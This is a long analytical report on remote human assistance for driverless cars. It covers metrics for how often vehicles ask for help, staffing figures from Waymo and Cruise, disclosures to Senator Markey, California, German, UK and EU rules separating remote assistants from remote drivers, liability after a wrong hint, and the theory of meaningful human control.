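Some cars will still need a technician. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) assigns this work to a field operator, a separate role from the remote operator and the fleet manager. A technician can move a car that has lost its connection or rejects every suggestion, but may have to get through the same traffic jam to reach it.

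At the March hearing, San Francisco's supervisors discussed whether Waymo could pay people who already work nearby, through companies such as DoorDash, to help stalled cars. These helpers could arrive sooner, but they would need training and secure access to the vehicles. City officials object to the current arrangement, in which firefighters and police become what Carroll called "default roadside assistance".

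An earthquake would make local help more important, because it could cut communications as well as power. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and argued that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Without a network, cars couldn't receive a blackout message or an order to park, and no agent could answer them. Each car would have to work out from a series of dark traffic signals that something was wrong across the area, and get out of the way by itself.

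## Measuring how much the system depends on people

None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned in 2026 would disclose how often its vehicles ask people for help, so outsiders have to estimate it from staffing numbers. Waymo's numbers are equally consistent with a car getting an answer every three miles or every thirty.

### The figures an assessor needs

| Figure | What it shows |
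|---|---|
| Requests per mile | How often the software registers a doubt that it sends to a person |
| Share of requests answered before the vehicle resolves them itself | How many requests actually use a person's judgement |
| Share of hints that change the plan | How often the answer makes a difference |
| Share of hints rejected | How often the ADS and the agent disagree |
| Agent error rate | How often the answer is wrong |
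| Response-time tail | How long the slowest answers take |
| Harm after a hint | Crashes, traffic violations and blocked roads that follow an accepted answer |

Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles and sends 20,000 requests, or one every 5 miles. The software resolves 16,000 of them before anyone answers, and people answer the other 4,000, or one every 25 miles. If 1,000 of those answers change what the car does, that is one change every 100 miles. A critic could cite one request every 5 miles and the company could cite one change every 100 miles, and both figures would be accurate.

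An assessor should count any answer that releases a waiting car as a change of plan, even if the route stays the same. When an agent told a Waymo car that it could cross a dark junction during the San Francisco blackout, the car kept its route, but it would not have moved without the answer.

To test the companies' claim that their software ignores dangerous advice, an assessor needs the share of wrong answers that the ADS rejects. The share of all answers rejected doesn't reveal this, and is easy to misread as a measure of safety. Suppose the ADS in the example rejects 200 of the 4,000 answers, and reviewers later find that 40 of the 4,000 were wrong. If only 10 of the wrong answers are among the 200, the ADS has rejected a quarter of the wrong answers and acted on the other 30. It has also rejected 190 good answers.

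Reviewers also need a large enough sample. If they find 10 mistakes in a random sample of 1,000 answers, the true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. If only 50 of those answers are about school buses, and all 50 are correct, the error rate on school bus questions could still be as high as 6%. A company would do better to review every answer to its rarest and most serious questions.

A low request rate can be a sign of overconfidence, as Waymo's freeway incidents suggest. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) argues that a car which recognises its limits and asks for help is well designed, and that the alternatives are cars that freeze or proceed with unwarranted confidence. An assessor can distinguish good driving from overconfidence by also counting the mistakes cars make without asking for help.

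### Slow answers

Averages are a poor guide to waiting times because they can hide a few long waits. If 990 requests each take 5 seconds and 10 take ten minutes, the average is 11 seconds and the median is 5. A company could fairly describe either as a matter of seconds, which is how Waymo describes its average. The ten-minute waits would show up only in a measure of the slowest responses, such as the time within which agents answer 99.9% of requests. That measure should also count requests that nobody answered, or a company could improve its figures by leaving slow requests unanswered.

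Senator Markey asked how long vehicles wait for a person, but the network delays that companies gave him leave out the time a request spends in the queue. Motional, at least, has better data, since its letter lists the time needed to connect and resolve a request among its measures of agents' performance.

### Harm after a hint

Crash reports leave out much of the harm. The Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin after an agent gave it a wrong answer broke the law but didn't hit anything. Zoox told the senator that its federal crash reports would mention any role its agents had played, but those reports cover only events serious enough to report.

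Remote driving is easier to trace because the federal reports record who was operating the vehicle. Tesla had filed 36 robotaxi incident reports by the September 2026 data release, according to UA.News, and remote operators were driving in five of them, or 14%. Tesla calls remote driving a last resort, so operators presumably do far less than 14% of the driving. Incidents therefore seem more frequent per mile when operators drive. This doesn't prove that operators drive worse than the software would have, since they take over when a car is already stuck, often in a tight space.

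A crash after a hint is harder to identify, because the ADS was still driving. An outsider may never learn of the hint unless the company mentions it in its written account.

### What Waymo's staffing figures imply

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time, and its cars drove more than four million miles a week. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* reports that the company had kept such numbers confidential until then.

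Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week. At four million miles a week, that is about 340 miles per agent-hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds, an agent can give at most 120 an hour, so the team can answer at most one request every 2.8 miles. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, so the team can give at most about 3.5 answers per ride, including those given while cars are empty.

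The 30 seconds per answer is an assumption. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* gives a similar figure of "a few tens of seconds" for a request, and operators took slightly longer, 33 to 51 seconds, in Schrank and colleagues' simulated tasks. The ceiling would be one request every 0.9 miles at 10 seconds per answer, or one every 5.7 miles at 60 seconds.

The actual rate could be far below the ceiling, because a company needs spare staff for surges and so agents spend part of their shifts waiting. Nobody outside Waymo knows how much. If agents are busy a tenth of the time, they give one answer for every 28 miles driven. Some of their work also has little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is clean, and the 70 include the team that deals with collisions and the police.

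The ceiling limits only the requests that agents answer, so the cars could also send more. If the software resolves four out of five requests before an agent answers, and those four take up none of the agents' time, the cars could send a request every 0.6 miles without overloading them.

The fleet has grown since February. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) still cited 70 agents in September, when Waymo had more than 3,800 cars. Waymo has not published a newer staffing figure, so dividing the current fleet by 70 may give a ratio of cars to agents that Waymo never had.

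### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, disclosed much more, though only after *The New York Times* had reported on the size of its support staff. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas. Cruise also told CNBC that it averaged one remote assistance session every four to five miles and had one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*.

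These numbers suggest that a session lasted about 19 to 48 seconds. That is 2–4% of the 16 to 20 minutes a car takes to drive four to five miles, assuming an average of 15 mph. An agent with 15 to 20 cars would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time.

Waymo's 43 cars per agent is two or three times Cruise's figure, but it includes cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. At the same assumed speed of 15 mph, that is about 1,600 cars on the road at a time, or 23 per agent, which is only slightly more than at Cruise.

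The public figures therefore don't show that Waymo's cars need help less often than Cruise's did. Waymo's rate is at most one answer every 2.8 miles, so it could be one every four to five miles. Waymo says software improvements have "materially reduced" its requests per mile over time, but it gives no numbers.

Vogt saw little to gain from reducing Cruise's rate much further, partly because having people review some situations was useful. A company can reasonably decide to keep asking people for help, which is another reason not to rank fleets by request rate alone.

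### What Motional's figure leaves open

Of the seven companies, only Motional has given a trend with numbers. It reported that obstacle requests fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%.

Suppose there were 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 about obstacles and 10 about other things. If the other 10 stayed the same, the total would have fallen to about 11, a drop of nearly 90%. If the total stayed at 100, obstacle requests would have fallen to 6 and all others would have risen from 10 to 94. Both results match the disclosure. Obstacle requests very probably did become rarer, because total interactions over the same distance would have had to grow fifteenfold for the number of obstacle requests to stay the same.

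### What the companies withheld, and why

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, puts the companies' refusal to disclose request rates first among its findings. It argues that frequent help would undermine their claims about autonomy. The report also found wide differences in practice:

- Waymo alone used agents overseas. About half of its agents were in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one.
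- One-way network delays varied between companies. Motional's was 300 milliseconds from the car to the agent but only 80 in the other direction.
- No federal standard sets a maximum delay for remote assistance, and the senator's staff found no research that identifies a dangerous one.

In a letter on 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate. He accepts that remote agents are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but argues that without proper oversight they can add risks.

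The companies gave several reasons for keeping the numbers private. Waymo called them trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. Tesla also cited trade secrets, and Nuro added security and privacy. May Mobility said that its rate was constantly changing and that, without standard definitions, the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading".

May Mobility has a point. Cruise counted "sessions", some of which its cars started before they were certain to need help. Waymo distinguishes the requests its cars send from the answers they receive, and in the example above those numbers differ by a factor of five. Miles aren't all comparable either. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state now carry no passenger. If cars ask most often at pick-ups and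 drop-offs, extra empty driving would lower the rate per mile without any improvement in the software. Reporting requests per ride as well would show this.

But inconsistent definitions are a reason to agree on one, and California's Public Utilities Commission has already set a standard measure, the two-minute stops that Waymo reported for the blackout. Waymo objects that each stop must be reviewed by hand to be sure the car needed outside help. The measure also misses any request that an agent answers within two minutes, even if the agent answers badly. Even so, it gives every company the same thing to count. The public rarely sees the results, because Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. It released the blackout total as an exception.

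Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging its ADS, since the software resolves most of them by itself. That is a fair objection to publishing the number alone. But the senator had also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's plan, which would have addressed the objection, and Waymo withheld that too.

Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason for not publishing figures than for withholding them from a regulator. Waymo said it was concerned that a letter to a senator might become public without legal protection. A regulator could collect detailed figures in confidence and publish yearly totals, which would reveal much less about a company's current engineering. Companies also have a weaker case for keeping error rates and harm secret than for keeping staffing plans secret, because errors and harm affect the people who share the road with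 the cars.

### Training, licences and shifts

The companies were more open about who their agents are and how they prepare them. This table draws on their letters and the Markey report.

| Company | Driving licence | Training | Usual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US, with at least five years' driving history | Coursework, shadowing and assisted practice | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | US | Multi-day course, simulations, then supervised work with live vehicles | 7 hours 45 minutes |
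| Motional | US, except for a few people whose disability prevents it | About 60 days, including closed-course practice | Not stated |
| Nuro | US, with a clean record | Structured qualification programme | Not stated |
| Tesla | US, held for at least three years | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, then simulated cases | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | US or Philippine, with a clean record | Lectures, simulations and supervised live work, with a test for each type of request | 9 hours |
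| Zoox | US | Training to California's requirements, repeated when tools or service areas change | Not stated |

The senator's office argues that a foreign licence is not equivalent to a US one, because road rules differ. Waymo replies that it trains its overseas agents on local rules, and it retests all agents every six months. A test on the types of questions agents answer is closer to the job than a general driving exam taken years ago, though an agent could reasonably need both. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, so that mistake is not evidence against the Philippine centres. Error rates for each centre would be much better evidence than a single case.

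Companies also differ in how they schedule shifts and breaks. May Mobility gives agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts with lunch and other breaks. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system reassigns their work. When requests are rare, long shifts may be fine, or having little to do may dull people's attention. Comparing mistakes in the first and last hours of a shift would help show which is true.

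The companies probably already have most of the data for these comparisons. Waymo and Zoox log what their agents do, and Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance tool. May Mobility records its agents' screens, which is especially useful because a reviewer can check what an agent could see before answering. No log contains what the car would have done without the answer, so engineers would have to replay the scene in simulation to find out.

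### The industry's best practice and the audit of Waymo

The main industry guidance is the best practice that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published in 2023. It distinguishes assistance from driving and covers how to train agents and how to respond to the event that triggers a request. Aurora says its programme conforms to the guidance. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD check its programme against it.

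Waymo (2025) announced that November that it had passed the audit. The auditors had reviewed the training and how the company applied its procedures, and spent several days observing work at a remote assistance facility. They checked whether the agents were assisting or driving, and also examined cybersecurity.

This is better evidence than a company's own assurance because outsiders watched the work, but it is evidence about procedures. Waymo's accounts of the audit include no request rate, agent error rate or response times, and no mention of a test of how often the software rejects wrong answers. Within two months of the announcement, agents fell behind during the San Francisco blackout and one gave the wrong answer in Austin. Neither event shows that the auditors made a mistake, since a company can follow its training and staffing procedures and still have too few people available on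 a bad day.

An auditor could measure agents' accuracy directly by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their ordinary queue, without telling them which were tests. Waymo already trains agents on recordings of real events, so it has much of the material. With 1,000 test scenes of stopped school buses, half with their lights flashing, an auditor could estimate how often agents miss the signal. The auditor could then feed the wrong answers to the driving software in simulation to see how many the car would have acted on.

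## How the law separates assistance from driving

California has stricter rules for people who drive a vehicle remotely than for people who advise it. The distinction affects where remote staff may work, what licence they need, which incidents the company reports and who may be liable after a crash. It is based on who is driving, which doesn't always reflect how much harm a person's mistake can do. For example, the agent whose wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin was giving assistance, while a Tesla operator who steers an empty car away from a wall at 2 mph is driving.

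### California's rules for remote staff

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test and deploy driverless vehicles. Its earlier rules had a single category, the "remote operator", but the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 separate remote drivers from remote assistants. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed both definitions to match SAE's after companies objected that its drafts did not fit industry standards.

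Many of the duties are the same for remote assistance and remote driving in California. Companies have to tell the DMV who their remote staff are, and those people need training and a valid driving licence. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the DMV accepts foreign licences, so people can do either job from abroad. Remote assistants and remote drivers must also be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop, so even an assistant has at least one power beyond giving advice.

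Under the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft before adoption, remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years, have no more than one violation point and have no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. The company must describe which driving tasks it may assign them and when, and how it will prevent fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but according to the Assembly's overview, no such limit applies to remote drivers of other vehicles.

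The draft also requires companies to describe their remote assistance in the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the road. They must explain what triggers a request, how long responses take and what the agent can see. They must also give the average and maximum delay between vehicle and agent, and describe how they tested that the system can handle the delay. Before issuing a permit, the DMV can now insist on the worst-case delays that companies mostly left out of their letters to Senator Markey.

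The distinction also affects what companies report. California now collects data on "vehicle immobilisations", in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or to drive it, whether at the scene or remotely. If an agent's advice gets the car moving again, the stop does not count. The figures would therefore include a car that a remote driver moved after 30 seconds, but could omit one that blocked a junction for ten minutes while it waited for advice.

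Waymo reported 1,593 stops during the San Francisco blackout. The DMV's definition would cover only the 60 or so after which people had to retrieve or move the car. The Public Utilities Commission's two-minute measure is better for studying slow answers.

The law also separates assistance from driving in how it handles traffic violations. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice applies when the ADS is driving and, according to the Assembly's overview, carries no specified penalty. A remote driver who ran a red light could presumably get an ordinary ticket, because the ADS would not have been driving.

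| In California | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid licence, which may be foreign | The same, held for three years; from July 2028 it must be valid for driving in California |
| Location | Anywhere | Anywhere until July 2028, then only the United States |
| A stuck car that this person gets moving | Not an immobilisation | An immobilisation |
| A traffic violation | Notice to the company | Probably a ticket for the person |

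### What SB 1246 adds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028. From then on, remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for the class of vehicle they drive, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026).

An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the May version of the bill also applied the location rule to remote assistants and required them to hold a California licence. That version also set a minimum ratio of remote staff to vehicles. Legislators dropped these requirements, so Waymo can keep using its agents in the Philippines. The law's opening findings still state that people "providing remote input" must be in the country to reduce delays, but the binding provision mentions only remote drivers.

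Other parts of the law do cover assistants. Companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect to run at once, and enough staff to respond immediately whenever a vehicle or an official requests support. There is an exception for mobile network failures outside the company's control. These requirements address surges like the one in the San Francisco blackout, but the communications requirement is based on the company's own planning, and Waymo did not plan for that surge.

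Cities and counties will be able to sue for up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. A long wait on the company's hotline, like the one during the blackout, could delay that request, so the penalty will work best if companies also obey the rule to answer officials' calls within 30 seconds.

Companies must give the DMV quarterly records of immobilisations, crashes and technicians' response times, and the DMV will publish summaries for each company. The required records do not include how often vehicles request help or how often agents give wrong answers.

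### Where a path or a nudge would fall

SB 1246 defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task fallback" in real time. It gives braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gears as examples. The DMV's draft describes the fallback as the response to a system failure or to the vehicle leaving the conditions it was designed for.

An agent who suggests a path around a double-parked lorry is not a remote driver under this definition, because nothing has failed and the ADS still steers and brakes. The law's definition of a remote assistant covers such advice, as well as "revised goals or tasks".

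Trajectory guidance is harder to classify. The operator sets both path and speed, and the car cannot reject them, which suggests that the operator is driving. But an operator who clicks on points several metres ahead isn't steering in real time in the ordinary sense.

A low-speed nudge could count as either assistance or driving. If an operator tells a car to move forward one metre and the ADS decides whether and how to do it, the command resembles a revised goal. If the car creeps forward while the operator holds down a button, the operator controls its acceleration in real time. Waymo's 2 mph tool for clearing a fast lane is probably closer to driving, particularly if the prompt goes straight to the car's controls. Waymo could avoid the question by giving the tool only to agents in the United States.

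The word "fallback" creates a gap in the DMV's definition. Suppose a car is working normally, within its design conditions, but is stuck between two parked vans. An operator abroad who steers it out remotely is plainly driving, but may not be performing a fallback, because nothing has failed. The SAE definition, which the DMV set out to match, avoids this gap by covering both the driving task and the fallback.

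It is also unclear whether SB 1246's definition governs its own location rule, because the law's definitions apply to one chapter of the Vehicle Code and the location rule is in another. A court would probably read the rule broadly, since the legislature's stated reason for it was delay, which affects a remote driver whether or not anything has failed. The legislature could remove the doubt by adopting the SAE wording before July 2028.

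The DMV, like SAE, counts recognising objects as part of the driving task. Read broadly, that would make nearly every remote assistant a driver, which can't be the intention, since the rules create a separate category for assistants. The examples of steering and braking are a better guide to what counts as driving.

### The federal position

No federal rule sets qualifications for remote assistants, and NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Since 2021, the agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. California will keep collecting the same reports if the federal requirement ends.

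On 3 September 2026 the Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles to 2030. The strategy creates no binding obligations, but in it the department plans an early step towards federal performance standards for driving systems, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). These standards could cover how a vehicle handles advice, though the strategy does not commit the department to that.

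On 3 August, after Senator Markey's March report, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. The bill would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and direct NHTSA to set minimum standards for how vehicles support first responders. It resembles California's emergency rules and would do little about a remote assistant's wrong answer on an ordinary trip. According to the Legal 500 article, the bill is unlikely to advance in this Congress, though it could become part of a later transport bill.

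The distinction between a driver and a vehicle also affects which level of government can act. NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers. SB 1246's findings describe the regulation of drivers as a traditional state power. A state therefore has clearer authority to regulate remote workers than to specify how the software must treat their advice.

### Germany's technical supervisor

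Germany has a legal role between adviser and driver. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles operating in approved areas. This person can switch off the automated driving and authorise manoeuvres, but does not steer.

If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition, then propose manoeuvres to the supervisor and send the data needed to judge them. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. The vehicle must also refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would put people at risk.

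German law's approach is close to fleet response, since the vehicle can reject a dangerous instruction, but it also gives the person a duty to judge the situation. If a supervisor cleared a vehicle to pass a stopped school bus without checking the signals, the company could not dismiss the answer as one input among many. The qualifications required of supervisors are correspondingly high, as the engineers in Schrank and colleagues' workplace experiment illustrate.

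Germany has a separate regulation for remote driving, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It treats the person at the remote controls as the vehicle's driver, with a driver's ordinary duties. Germany therefore separates remote driving from the job that involves no steering, as California does, but it does not treat the latter as mere advice.

### The UK and the EU

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle "travels autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. Waymo's cars would pass this test, because its agents do not watch a car until it sends a request. If an agent continuously watched a car in order to stop it in an emergency, the car might lose its self-driving status, even if the monitoring made it safer.

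The Act puts responsibility on companies. One company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a vehicle has no responsible person on board, a licensed operator oversees its journeys and deals with problems. Many of the operator's duties, including any that concern remote staff, depend on regulations made under the Act.

Other British law mostly governs remote driving. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended a ban on remote driving from abroad, mainly because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country. That problem would remain however fast the connection was, unlike California's concern about delay.

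Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. It does not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 excludes products covered by certain older safety laws, including the EU's vehicle approval rules, from most of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components.

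The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles currently allows for a "remote intervention operator" but prohibits that person from driving and requires the vehicle to keep performing the driving task. A company that wanted its remote staff to drive would need permission under national rules such as Germany's.

### Wansley's case against relying on the line

Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, argues that remote workers need regulation whether they advise a vehicle or drive it. His essay *Backroom Drivers*, forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology and announced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026), calls both groups "remote facilitators". He considers both roles safety-critical because these workers can change how a vehicle moves without touching its controls.

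He identifies several ways remote help can fail. The connection may slow or drop, a surge of requests may overwhelm the staff, and a person may misread the scene or become tired. Only connection problems are clearly worse for remote driving than for remote assistance. The Austin school bus and San Francisco blackout incidents are examples of the other failures, and both involved remote assistants.

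Wansley wants regulators to look for unreasonable risks before they cause harm, while leaving companies free to decide how to manage them. He makes three proposals:

- Adversarial audits would have someone actively search for weaknesses, for example by giving agents misleading scenes.
- Emergency simulations could test whether a company's staff would cope with a blackout or an earthquake.
- Emergency geofencing would let officials keep vehicles out of an area. California already requires companies to direct their fleets away within two minutes of such a message.

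Supporters of a firm line between assistance and driving also have good arguments. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation objected that an early version of the bill imposed the same requirements on remote drivers and assistants despite the "vast differences" between their tasks. For example, delay matters far more to steering than to advice. The foundation also preferred performance standards to fixed rules, which is close to Wansley's approach.

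Strict rules for assistants could make vehicles less safe. If every answer required an expensive specialist, companies would have a reason to design cars that request help less often.

These arguments support different rules for assistance and driving, but they don't justify leaving assistance largely unmeasured. Limits on delay and tests of driving skill should depend on whether a person drives. Requirements to measure wrong answers and prepare for surges in requests should apply wherever a person's answer can set a car in motion. California's safety case and staffing rules go some way towards this, but its reporting rules don't.

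### Who may be liable after a wrong hint

If the Waymo in Austin had hit a child after the agent wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals, the child's family could have brought several claims. Calling the agent an "assistant" would not have defeated those claims.

The most direct claim would be that the agent was negligent. US employers are generally liable for employees' negligence at work, so the family would normally sue the company, which has more money and insurance than the agent. If a contractor employed the agent, the family could sue the contractor as well. Waymo might then argue that it was not responsible for the contractor's staff, but the strength of that argument would depend on how closely Waymo controlled their work.

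The family could also claim that the company itself was careless in how it worded the prompt and in letting the car rely on a single answer. A jury could find that a reasonable company would have anticipated the mistake.

In a product liability claim, the family could argue that the car's software was defectively designed because it acted on an answer it could not check when a safer alternative was available, such as waiting for the stop arms to fold. Waymo insists that its ADS has final authority, which would help this argument because Waymo could then hardly blame the agent alone. If the software had instead rejected a correct answer and caused a crash, the claim would be almost entirely about the product.

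To prove any of this, the family would need the company's records of the vehicle's question, the agent's answer, the video the agent saw and the software's estimate of whether the bus was signalling. They could demand these in a lawsuit, but might not know at first that anyone had given advice. California's draft rules require a company that tests vehicles to be able to pay $5 million in damages, but this protects victims only once they have established a claim.

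Calling the person who assists the vehicle a driver would make that person a potential defendant, who could also face traffic or criminal charges. It might not change who pays damages, because California's Vehicle Code already treats whoever engages the automated technology as the vehicle's operator when nobody is in the driver's seat. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) notes that a "person" under the code can be a corporation.

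In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, is liable for injuries that the vehicle's operation causes, up to €10 million per event for an autonomous vehicle. The family would therefore not have to establish whether the supervisor or the software was at fault. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. A remote driver is liable like any other driver, unless they can show that they were not at fault.

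The UK also compensates the victim first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The company, its contractor and its software supplier would dispute responsibility for the wrong hint afterwards. The Law Commission recommended that remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

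The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, could make a remote agent's hint part of a product claim. It covers software and digital services that a product needs to perform its functions. A victim could argue that remote assistance is such a service because some cars cannot finish a trip without it. The company might reply that a human agent's judgement is not a digital service, and courts will have to decide.

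## What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control requires people to keep enough control over an autonomous system to direct it and to answer for what it does. This standard is separate from liability, because a court can decide who pays for a crash without deciding whether anyone was in control of the car. People disagree mainly about timing. Some think control requires a person who can step in at the moment of decision, while others think people can exercise it earlier, through how they design and deploy the system.

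### From weapons to road vehicles

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit harm from weapons, called for international law to require such control over individual attacks. In a briefing on UK policy, Article 36 (2015) said that control must mean more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer. It also wants people to reason legally and morally about each attack.

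Scholars disagreed about when that reasoning has to happen. The philosopher Peter Asaro insisted that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda replied that commanders can exercise control beforehand if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, when they decide which weapons to use and where.

States have not settled the matter either. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to develop rules on autonomous weapons but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

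Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, brought the idea to road vehicles. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) gave what they describe as the first full philosophical account of the idea and used self-driving cars as its main civilian example. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) applied the concept to convoys of partly automated lorries.

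### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. The person may lack information or options, may influence only the least important parts of the process, or may not understand what the machine can do.

To find out what else control needs, they turned to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which has two conditions.

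One condition is that the process behind the action responds to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the agent to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Severe agoraphobia can prevent this. Someone with the condition may see that a person in the street needs help, and recognise this as a reason to go outside, but still be unable to go.

The other condition is that the process is the person's own, meaning that they have accepted responsibility for it. For example, people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin know that they chose a random method, so they are still responsible for the result.

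In Fischer and Ravizza's account, people can be responsible for their actions without a special power to escape cause and effect. If responsibility required such a power, handing any decision to software might end human responsibility for that decision. Their account lets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat software as part of the process through which people act. They adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking, and ownership into one called tracing. A system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

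### Tracking

To satisfy the tracking condition, a system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. It has to respond both to the facts and to what people have reason to want, given those facts.

A system can produce good results without being under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and ask what the system would do if circumstances were different. They describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that recognises roadworks only by their orange cones may do well until a crew uses barriers instead.

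The driver of a Tesla Model S died in 2016 when the car, on Autopilot, failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) uses this crash as an example of failed tracking. The car responded to the driver's immediate intentions, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that. It did not avoid the lorry or recognise that he was not going to intervene. If it had recognised this, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

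Their example of a car that passes the test is fictional. Lucy is driving home by hand in thick fog and intends to keep going straight, unaware that a wrecked car lies ahead. Her car cuts the engine and swerves around the wreck. It overrides what she is doing at that moment in order to carry out her wider plan of getting home safely.

Tracking does not have to be perfect. Designers need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each use, and they can meet it by changing the car or its surroundings. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy the tracking condition on roads that keep cyclists in a separate lane.

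### Tracing

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

The person does not need to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it because they decided to drink before driving.

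Partly automated cars can fail this condition. Suppose a carmaker knows that its software misses some obstacles, but its terms and conditions make the driver responsible for every crash. The driver accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the car can do. Nobody then has both the technical understanding and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

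Suppose the safety director of a robotaxi company knows from tests that its cars handle heavy snow badly. She accepts that people will blame her if one crashes in it, and she keeps the fleet in its depots whenever forecasters expect snow. This arrangement satisfies tracing, even though she never drives the cars. It also shows that tracing can put someone in a position to prevent a crash, as well as identify someone to blame afterwards.

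### Whose reasons count

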